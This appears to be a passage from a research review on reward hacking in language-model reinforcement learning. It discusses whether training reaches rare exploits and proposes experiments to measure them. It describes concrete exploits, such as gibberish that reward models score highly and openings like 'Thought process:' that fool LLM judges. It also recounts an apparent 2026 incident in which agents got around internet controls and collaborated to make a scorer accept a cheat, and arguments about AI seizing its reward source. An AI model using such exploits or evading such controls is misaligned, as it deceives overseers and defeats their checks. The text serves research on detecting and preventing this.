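The policies in these proofs can be very hard to reach by sampling. In the heavy-tailed example, an output that scores above 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the original model. If the policy did not change during a run of 256,000 rollouts, the run would have about a 1 in 3,900 chance of producing such an output. The best output in the run would typically score about 60.

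Some training methods would also give such an output no special weight. GRPO scales rewards within each group of attempts, so if only one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets the same weight whether its reward is 1 or a million. The larger reward does, however, make the ordinary differences in quality between the other seven attempts count for almost nothing.

Training could still reach extreme scores in stages. A policy that has learned to produce outputs scoring 60 may be more likely to sample one that scores 100, and reinforcing that output may lead to others. Whether this happens depends on how the high-scoring outputs relate to one another, which the size of the tail doesn't determine. Kwa and colleagues say that the result depends on the dynamics of training. They think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would grow together than that training would settle on the low-divergence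 policies in their proof.

They are more pessimistic about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed value. A policy at that limit can still get more reward by making its rare hacks more severe, and it can free up divergence for them by letting its ordinary answers get worse. They think the true reward would then probably end up close to where it started.

Kwa and colleagues looked further into Starling's tail than sampling allows by using a search method that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best string it found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama, so Llama would write it about once in 10⁵⁸² attempts. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama. Kwa and colleagues note that they covered only a tiny part of the possible strings and that a stronger search might find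 a heavy tail.

### What stronger searches find

Later attacks on reward models did find much more damaging outputs, and one of the papers compared them with the results of ordinary training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained an attacker to write responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored badly. The attacker's reward was

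R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the score from the model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second model, and λ was between 8 and 12. This applied only when R₁ was above the original policy's average for the prompt. Otherwise the attacker earned less, so it had to keep R₁ high.

For comparison, they trained an ordinary policy on the first reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results, which should have made it more likely to exploit the reward model's errors. Four people then compared responses without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the reward model gave a higher score to a response that the people considered worse. Each figure is based on 50 examples, with a standard error of up to about six percentage points.

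| Reward model | Ordinary policy, trained too long | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 18% | 79% |

The attacker found that the Skywork model rewarded responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model still rewarded long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the largest model rewarded responses without punctuation. In a separate experiment with a simulated true reward, the attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts, while the ordinary policy succeeded on 7.6%. The ordinary policy's responses were often good, with small quirks such as too much formatting.

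The attacker and the ordinary policy started from the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained for about the same time. Gradient training from those weights could therefore reach the bad responses, but training on the proxy reward alone did not. Unlike the ordinary policy, the attacker was also trained using a second reward model's disagreement with the proxy, which provided a gradient toward those responses.

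The comparison measures how bad the high-scoring responses were, not how high they scored. The attacker needed only an above-average score, so this experiment can't show whether training can reach the most extreme scores. When Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacks to the reward model's training data, later policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality fell. Some of the errors that the attacker exposed therefore probably also contribute to reward hacking in ordinary training.

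The best evidence on extreme scores comes from *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* by Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied emergent misalignment. They trained a policy with GRPO but scrambled its responses before the reward model scored them. In one version, a fixed random permutation replaced each token with another. The policy might begin by writing a normal sentence, but the reward model would receive gibberish. Training then rewarded the policy for responses that scored highly after scrambling.

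The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a public benchmark for reward models. Answers from GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average, and random tokens scored −3.4. The scrambled responses started at −18.2, and only about 1% of them beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. By the end of training they averaged 43.8, and all 800 test responses beat the GPT-5 answers. One response to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog contained repeated programming terms and fragments of several languages, and scored 43.75.

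Ordinary policy-gradient updates can therefore reach an extreme exploit. The method used a modest learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and relied only on the reward model's scores. It differed from normal training in having no penalty for drift and, more importantly, in starting from a different point. The permutation turned every response into gibberish from the first step, so GRPO could compare gibberish responses with each other and reinforce the higher-scoring ones.

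A region of low reward separates a policy without the permutation from the high-scoring gibberish. If the policy's answers already score near 17 and most gibberish scores below zero, nearly every move towards gibberish lowers its reward. It would have to sample one of the rare high-scoring strings directly, and a language model gives such strings very low probabilities. This is a plausible reason why developers with a good reward model don't usually see their models drift into this kind of text. But Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on the same reward model without the permutation, so nobody knows how much of the gap between 17 and 44 ordinary training would have closed.

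The scores also changed abruptly with length. In another version of the attack, the first 1,792 tokens of a response scored about 7, while all 2,048 tokens scored over 30. Anyone building such a response piece by piece would see little sign that the score was about to jump. The policy avoided this problem because it wrote long responses during training and could improve them as a whole.

### An exploit that training found first

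Ordinary training against a judge that can only answer yes or no has produced an exploit that later searches barely improved on. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge to compare each response with a reference answer. In one run, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model had stopped answering the questions and was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct.

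The researchers then tried ten such phrases and symbols on a range of judges. On school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 90.9% of the time, a single colon 90.8% and "Solution" 90.5%. Other judges made the same mistake less often. Averaged over five sets of questions and all ten responses, GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%.

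Zhao and colleagues also searched automatically for phrases similar to the ones they knew. One phrase they found, "mental process", fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 21.1% for "Thought process:". So neither the colon nor "mental process" beat the openings from the collapsed run on these problems. With the Qwen judge, those openings were already within ten percentage points of the maximum, so nothing could have beaten them by much.

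This exploit was probably easy to reach because it is the beginning of an ordinary answer. A model that explains its reasoning often starts with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step", so it only has to stop early to produce the exploit. The researchers didn't have to scramble the model's tokens or give it a second judge to disagree with. Another of their runs did not collapse, and they don't report how often the collapse occurs. The example therefore shows that ordinary training can reach this exploit, but not how reliably.

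The flaw was also fairly easy to repair. The researchers took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to the training data. Judges trained with these examples accepted almost none of the ten responses, although none had appeared in the added examples. After such a repair, a policy would have to find a less obvious exploit, and those that remained might well be harder to reach.

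### Extreme behaviour that training never rewarded

A model that never had a chance to tamper with its reward during training might still do so later, by reasoning about where its rewards came from and taking control of the source when it can. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares this to a bear cub that learns to behave well because a person gives it fish. Once the bear is a grown grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish.

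Arbital makes a related point about agents that gain new options. An agent trained to make people smile might make them happy while it has no other means. If it later becomes able to do something much more extreme, its behaviour could change sharply even though its goal has stayed the same. Neither argument requires training to have found the extreme behaviour, but both assume that the model has learned to pursue reward or some similar measure across situations, and there is limited evidence that models learn to do this.

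*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got around the controls on their internet access in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of Greenblatt's inquiry with METR, reports that the agents had a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept it. A general disposition to pursue the score, combined with planning while the agents ran, could have produced this outcome, so the incident does not prove that training had found an extreme point in parameter space.

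## Experiments that would decide the question

Researchers seldom know how likely a model was to use an exploit before reinforcement learning began. When a run ends in reward hacking, they therefore can't tell whether training reached the exploit by chance or by following gradual increases in reward. An experiment that sets this initial probability in advance would distinguish the two explanations.

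### Planting exploits of known rarity

The experiment uses one model, one set of programming problems and one training recipe with 256,000 rollouts. The researchers build a loophole into the test suite and prepare six starting policies, which sample the exploit with probabilities from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁸. They train each policy with 20 seeds and count the runs in which at least half of the final rollouts contain the exploit.

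The sampling formula, 1 − exp(−pN), gives the share of runs that should produce the exploit at least once. The table is based on the assumption that every such run then learns the exploit. Under that assumption, the counts in the last two columns would each have a probability below 2.5%.

| Starting probability p | Expected hacking runs out of 20 | Surprisingly many | Surprisingly few |
|---|---|---|---|
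| 10⁻³ | 20 | – | 19 or fewer |
| 10⁻⁴ | 20 | – | 19 or fewer |
| 10⁻⁵ | 18.5 | – | 15 or fewer |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 | 9 or more | 0 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 3 or more | – |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 | 2 or more | – |

If the exploit's starting probability is p = 10⁻⁷, the formula predicts an average of 0.5 hacking runs out of 20, so ten would be strong evidence of a slope leading to the exploit. For half the runs to sample it by chance, its average probability during training would have to be about 27 times its starting value. People who think exploits are broad expect an excess like this because they think partial versions of most exploits earn some reward, while people who think extreme exploits are narrow expect counts near or below the formula's prediction, and almost no hacking at 10⁻⁸.

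A shortfall at higher p would suggest that honest solutions crowd the exploit out. If p halved every 100 steps, for example, only about 6 of the 20 runs at 10⁻⁵ would sample the exploit. But a shortfall could also occur because some runs sample the exploit without learning it. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would record every appearance of the exploit. They would also insert one successful exploit into the first batch of some extra runs and measure the share a of these runs in which hacking takes over. If each appearance takes hold independently with probability a and there is no crowding out, the expected share of hacking runs is 1 − exp(−apN), which is 23% for a = 0.1 and p = 10⁻⁵.

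### Setting the probability

Fine-tuning on cheating examples can produce the higher probabilities, but a share of one in ten million would require ten million examples. The share of cheating examples in the data also may not equal p. Khalifa and colleagues found that the share matters, and they contrast this with a 2025 report by Souly and colleagues that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough regardless of dataset size.

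An artificial exploit would avoid this problem. The researchers could train the policy to begin each answer with a random k-digit serial number, and have the test suite accept any answer with one particular number. Each rollout would then find the exploit with probability 10⁻ᵏ. Only the complete number earns reward, so no slope leads to it, and both sides should expect the formula to hold. A small reward for each correct leading digit would add a slope. Finding a seven-digit number would then take about ten rollouts per digit, plus the training needed to learn each digit, instead of ten million rollouts.

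After calibrating the experiment with these two versions, the researchers would repeat it with an ordinary exploit, such as rewriting a test, at the same starting probabilities. If ordinary exploits took over more often than the serial numbers did without partial credit, something other than chance must have helped training find them.

The main confound is that planting an exploit can change more than p. A model that has seen cheating examples may become more likely to cheat in general. Researchers could check for this by fine-tuning a control policy on the same number of cheating examples that the test suite rejects. They would also need to keep the recipe fixed, because it greatly affected when hacking began in the runs of Deng and colleagues.

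Two exploits with the same p can spread at different rates under the same recipe. In a simplified model, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) separates the direct reinforcement of accepted hacks from "leakage", the effect that learning to answer correctly has on hacking. Leakage can slow hacking without stopping it. An exploit that resembles honest answers may therefore spread faster than an equally rare one that does not.

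The 120 runs for one exploit would take about 5,900 hours on A100 processors at the speed Deng and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B. Using a small model on short puzzles would take much less processor time.

### The nearest experiments so far

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) has the most similar design. It plants 14 ways to fool a language-model judge, such as answering only "Thought process:", in a policy's fine-tuning data. The exploits are split into three groups. Each exploit makes up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, depending on its group, and the groups swap rates across three seeds. A control policy's fine-tuning data contains none of the exploits. Before reinforcement learning, the paper samples each policy 16 times on 250 problems to measure how often it uses each exploit.

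This design is better suited to showing which of several fairly common exploits becomes dominant than to showing how training finds a rare one. Even the lowest share, 0.3%, is three times the highest probability in the table. The 4,000 samples also can't distinguish an exploit with p = 10⁻⁵ from one with p = 10⁻⁸, because neither is likely to appear. Since all 14 exploits compete in the same run, one may fail only because another spread first.

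*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies a rare but legitimate action. Small models learn from a corpus in which a key usually works, and the best response after two failures is to switch to a hammer. The researchers trained ten base models at each level of rarity, with groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts. When the switch was rare, reinforcement learning often cut its probability by between a quarter and a half, because training kept rewarding the key, which crowded out the switch. But runs of the same configuration could end differently. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules, yet the probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points, evidently because learning from other rules carried over. The sampling formula leaves out this effect.

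There is also some evidence of slopes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted various biases in a grader and found that hacking began between steps 68 and 478, starting later for biases less associated with genuine success in the first 60 steps. Training may first reinforce some biases because they accompany good work, but the biases also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

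### Estimating a probability of one in ten million

For an ordinary exploit, the researchers need an estimate of p before training. Seeing ten cases of an exploit with p = 10⁻⁷ by direct sampling would take about 10⁸ rollouts, nearly 400 times as many as the training run uses. If the exploit is one fixed string, they can instead calculate p by multiplying the model's probabilities for its tokens. But a model can rewrite a test in too many ways for anyone to add up all their probabilities.

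Importance sampling uses a second model, called the proposal, that produces the exploit more often. If y₁ to y_k are rollouts from the proposal, the estimate is

(1/k) Σ h(yᵢ) π(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ),

where h is 1 if the rollout shows the exploit and 0 otherwise, π is the rollout's probability under the starting policy, and q is its probability under the proposal. Suppose the proposal raises the probability of every form of the exploit by a factor of a million, from a total of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹. About 50 of 500 rollouts will show the exploit, each with a weight of 10⁻⁶, and the estimate is 50 × 10⁻⁶/500 = 10⁻⁷.

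Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the proposal distribution by adding a vector to the target model's activations. They can estimate probabilities of harmful answers around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples, and need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They also apply the method to sycophancy. However, they need examples of the behaviour to build the vector.

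In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights by gradient training and don't need such examples. They train the proposal to do something that makes the event more likely, such as issuing a delete command when the event is a successful deletion without permission. For test-rewriting, the equivalent might be opening the test file for editing. They tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, using models with up to about 2.6 billion weights. For one family of events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for the training of the proposal.

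That may still not be accurate enough for the planting experiment. For GPT-2 and events below 10⁻⁷, 95% of the estimates from 128 samples were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the truth on average. If the researchers estimated p at 10⁻⁷ and the true value was 16 times higher, the formula would give 6.7 hacking runs out of 20, with about a 9% chance of ten or more. The researchers would need to average many estimates before treating ten runs as proof of a slope.

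Importance sampling can also miss some forms of the exploit. If the proposal always replaces the test with a printed message, but the starting policy more often changes the expected answer, the estimate will usually be too low. Yang and colleagues warn that the importance weights of the sampled rollouts can't show whether the proposal covers the rest.

Researchers can also concentrate sampling on promising answers while the model is still writing them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically group unfinished answers by the model's internal activations and give each group about the same number of continuations. Suppose one of 100 answers has begun to edit the test file. The method might continue 50 copies of it, each with a weight of 0.0002, and 50 of the others, each with a weight of 0.0198, so that the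 weights still add up to 1. The estimate is correct on average for any choice of groups, but a poor choice makes it noisier. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a related method for models whose activations are hidden. It defines a series of increasingly severe behaviours and multiplies the probabilities of each step in the series, so seven steps of 0.1 each give 10⁻⁷.

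Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, measured rarity across inputs rather than parameters. They estimated how often small models that always chose the most probable next token would output a particular token on random inputs. They limited each method to 65,536 calls to the model and checked the estimates against about 4.3 billion random inputs. Importance sampling did best. Activation extrapolation, their alternative, fits a distribution to the model's activations or outputs and extends it into the tail, so it doesn't need to find an input that produces the token.

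Parulekar and Liu (2026) continue this work in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They note that importance sampling often estimates the probability of the rarest tokens as zero, while the main extrapolation method tends to overestimate it. In the planting experiment, an underestimate of p would look like a slope, and an overestimate like crowding out.

The probability also varies between prompts. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A few unusual problems might therefore account for most of an exploit's average probability.

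In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) give a way to estimate how much these unusual prompts contribute. They measure the probability of a behaviour on each of several hundred prompts and extrapolate from the ten highest. In their model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the riskiest prompt by about the same factor. If the riskiest prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4. For 10,000 prompts it should be about 2.7, or p = 0.002. That one prompt would add 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the average over all 10,000, twice the intended total for a policy at 10⁻⁷. In one test, they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

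### Exploits among random weight changes

Researchers could measure solution density separately for exploits and honest solutions. Solution density is the chance that adding random noise to a model's weights improves its score by at least a given margin m. In an environment such as Countdown-Code, researchers can score every altered copy of the model on both the proxy and the true reward. The exploit density is the share of copies whose proxy reward rises by at least m while their true reward does not rise. The honest density is the share whose true reward rises by at least m.

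If exploits occupy broad regions, their density should stay measurable at large margins m and grow with model size. If extreme exploits are narrow, their density should fall steeply as m increases, and the copies with the largest gains should be honest. The ratio between the densities of exploits and honest solutions matters more than either density alone, since larger models may have more of both nearby.

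Gan and Isola ran the closest experiment, measuring the density of higher benchmark scores. They also calculated one minus the average correlation between the copies' rankings on different tasks. Applied to the proxy and the true reward, this measure would be 0 if the two rankings were identical and about 1 if they were unrelated.

Model size is the main confound because the same noise per weight moves a larger model further, so researchers should repeat the measurement at equal total distances. They should also score the copies with the sampling settings used in training. One of Khalifa and colleagues' models hacked in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the most probable token, but in 85.0% when it sampled at random. Finding no exploits, even among 5,000 copies, would be only weak evidence that training could not reach one.

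### Volumes of matched checkpoints

To compare local volumes, researchers would train several honest and several hacking models from the same starting weights and choose checkpoints with equal proxy reward. They would then estimate the volume around each checkpoint, using the same inputs and settings. The hacking models should have smaller volumes than the honest ones if exploits occupy narrow regions, and similar or larger volumes if exploits occupy broad regions.

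Scherlis and Belrose's experiment with poisoned image classifiers is the closest precedent, and it shows the main confound, which is that volume also depends on how much a network has learned. Researchers could also require the checkpoints to have moved equally far from the starting policy, but they might not be able to match both distance and reward.

The result could also depend on which networks count as similar. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strict region, where networks must give almost the same outputs as the original, from a looser one, where they only need a low loss. Models that rewrite the tests but print different messages all belong to the looser region, but many lie outside the strict one. The exploit could therefore have a larger volume than the honest solution under one definition and a smaller one under the other.

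A small difference would be impossible to interpret, because the method might underestimate one type of model more than the other and so reverse their order. Agreement across many pairs of models and several versions of the estimator would be more convincing.

### Return tests

A return test measures how strongly training pulls a model back to an exploit. Researchers take a model that uses the exploit, disturb it, resume reinforcement learning with the loophole still open, and count the relapses. They can disturb the model by adding random noise to its weights or by retraining it on honest examples until it almost stops hacking. Repeating this with larger disturbances shows how far the weights must move before only half the runs relapse.

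If the exploit has a large basin, models should relapse even after large disturbances. If the basin is small, they should relapse only when they are still close to the exploit, and otherwise learn an honest solution or another exploit. Honest models need the same test, because if noise makes them start hacking too, the hacking models' relapses may only show that the noise damaged their ability to solve the problems, which gives the exploit a larger advantage.

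When a model that learned an exploit is retrained to solve problems honestly, the main confound in measuring relapse is the probability that it still samples the exploit. If that probability is still 10⁻⁴, practically every further training run will sample the exploit, so 20 relapses in 20 runs would be unsurprising. A controlled experiment would compare the retrained model with one that never hacked but has the same probability of sampling the exploit and solves as many problems. If both start hacking equally often and equally soon, sampling explains the relapse rate. If the retrained model relapses more often or sooner, its earlier training has left it in a region of parameter space from which the exploit is easier to learn.

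In the nearest result, Soligo and colleagues used a penalty to keep models' misalignment narrow, and the models became generally misaligned when training continued without the penalty. The models learned from demonstrations, so sampling played no part in their training. Denison and colleagues found that some reward tampering survived retraining, but this doesn't show whether further reinforcement learning would have made the tampering common again.

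A low relapse rate after random noise would be ambiguous. If the exploit's basin has tentacles, as the oscillators' basins do, most disturbed models will not return to the exploit, even though training from many ordinary starting points would still lead to it.

### Other optimisers and wider smoothing

To test whether exploits are sharp or flat, researchers could train the same starting policy with ordinary policy gradients, with gradient regularisation at several strengths, and with evolution strategies, which optimise reward averaged over weight noise, at several noise widths. If exploits are sharp in many directions, hacking should disappear at some noise width that preserves honest performance, whereas if they are flat, it should persist at every such width.

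The runs must continue well past the point where a model starts to hack under ordinary training, because flattening can delay an exploit without preventing it. In the closest existing experiments, gradient regularisation prevented one exploit in Ackermann and colleagues' runs but only delayed another in those of Deng, Huang and colleagues. The main confound is that a run may never encounter the exploit, as may have happened when Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies.

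Starting from a model that already hacks would remove this confound. Researchers would switch the model to evolution strategies, sample its answers randomly, and compare it with an honest model under the same noise. If the hacking model abandoned the exploit and the honest model kept its skills, smoothing would have made the exploit unstable. Difficulty in finding the exploit could not explain the result, because the model started with it. If both models lost their reward, the noise was too wide.

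### Search and training as compute grows

Comparing the exploits found by search with those found by training could show whether more compute brings training closer to the highest-reward exploits. Researchers would fix a reward model, then run ordinary reinforcement learning and the strongest available search at compute budgets of, for example, 1, 10 and 100 units. At each budget, they would record the highest average proxy reward each method reached and use human ratings or another independent measure to identify exploits.

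The gap should narrow as the budget grows if training can reach extreme exploits in stages. If training has to find them by chance, ten times as many rollouts should only turn up exploits about ten times rarer, and the gap may hardly change. The closest existing work either compares attackers with ordinary policies at a single budget or trains a policy on scrambled text without an ordinary run for comparison.

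A change in the gap between the best score found by search and the score reached by training would not settle the question alone. The gap could narrow because the search has stalled, since the best score it finds is only a lower bound on the maximum, or because training has improved the model's honest answers. It could widen because the search makes better use of additional compute, even if training is also finding worse exploits. Researchers would need to vary the search method and report exploits separately from honest gains.

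### Exploits that nobody has found

An exact measure of true reward can reveal exploits that nobody expected, but only if the model tries them. In Countdown-Code, every attempt that passes the test without solving the puzzle counts as a hack, whatever trick the model used.

The Good–Turing method can estimate the total probability of exploits that haven't yet occurred. If a fixed policy shows five kinds of exploit exactly once each in 256,000 rollouts, the chance that the next rollout will show a new kind is estimated at about 5/256,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. That probability could belong to a single exploit or be divided among 20,000 exploits with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each.

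Activation extrapolation might eventually estimate the combined probability of all exploits without finding any of them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. But so far they have tested extrapolation only on single tokens in small models, where it did worse than importance sampling. It also requires a formal definition of the event, and we have no formula for whether an answer has really helped someone.

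Even a computable stand-in for true reward may share the proxy's flaws. If the separate tests omit the same unusual input as the training tests, a program that fails only on that input will pass both sets, and researchers will count it as an honest solution.
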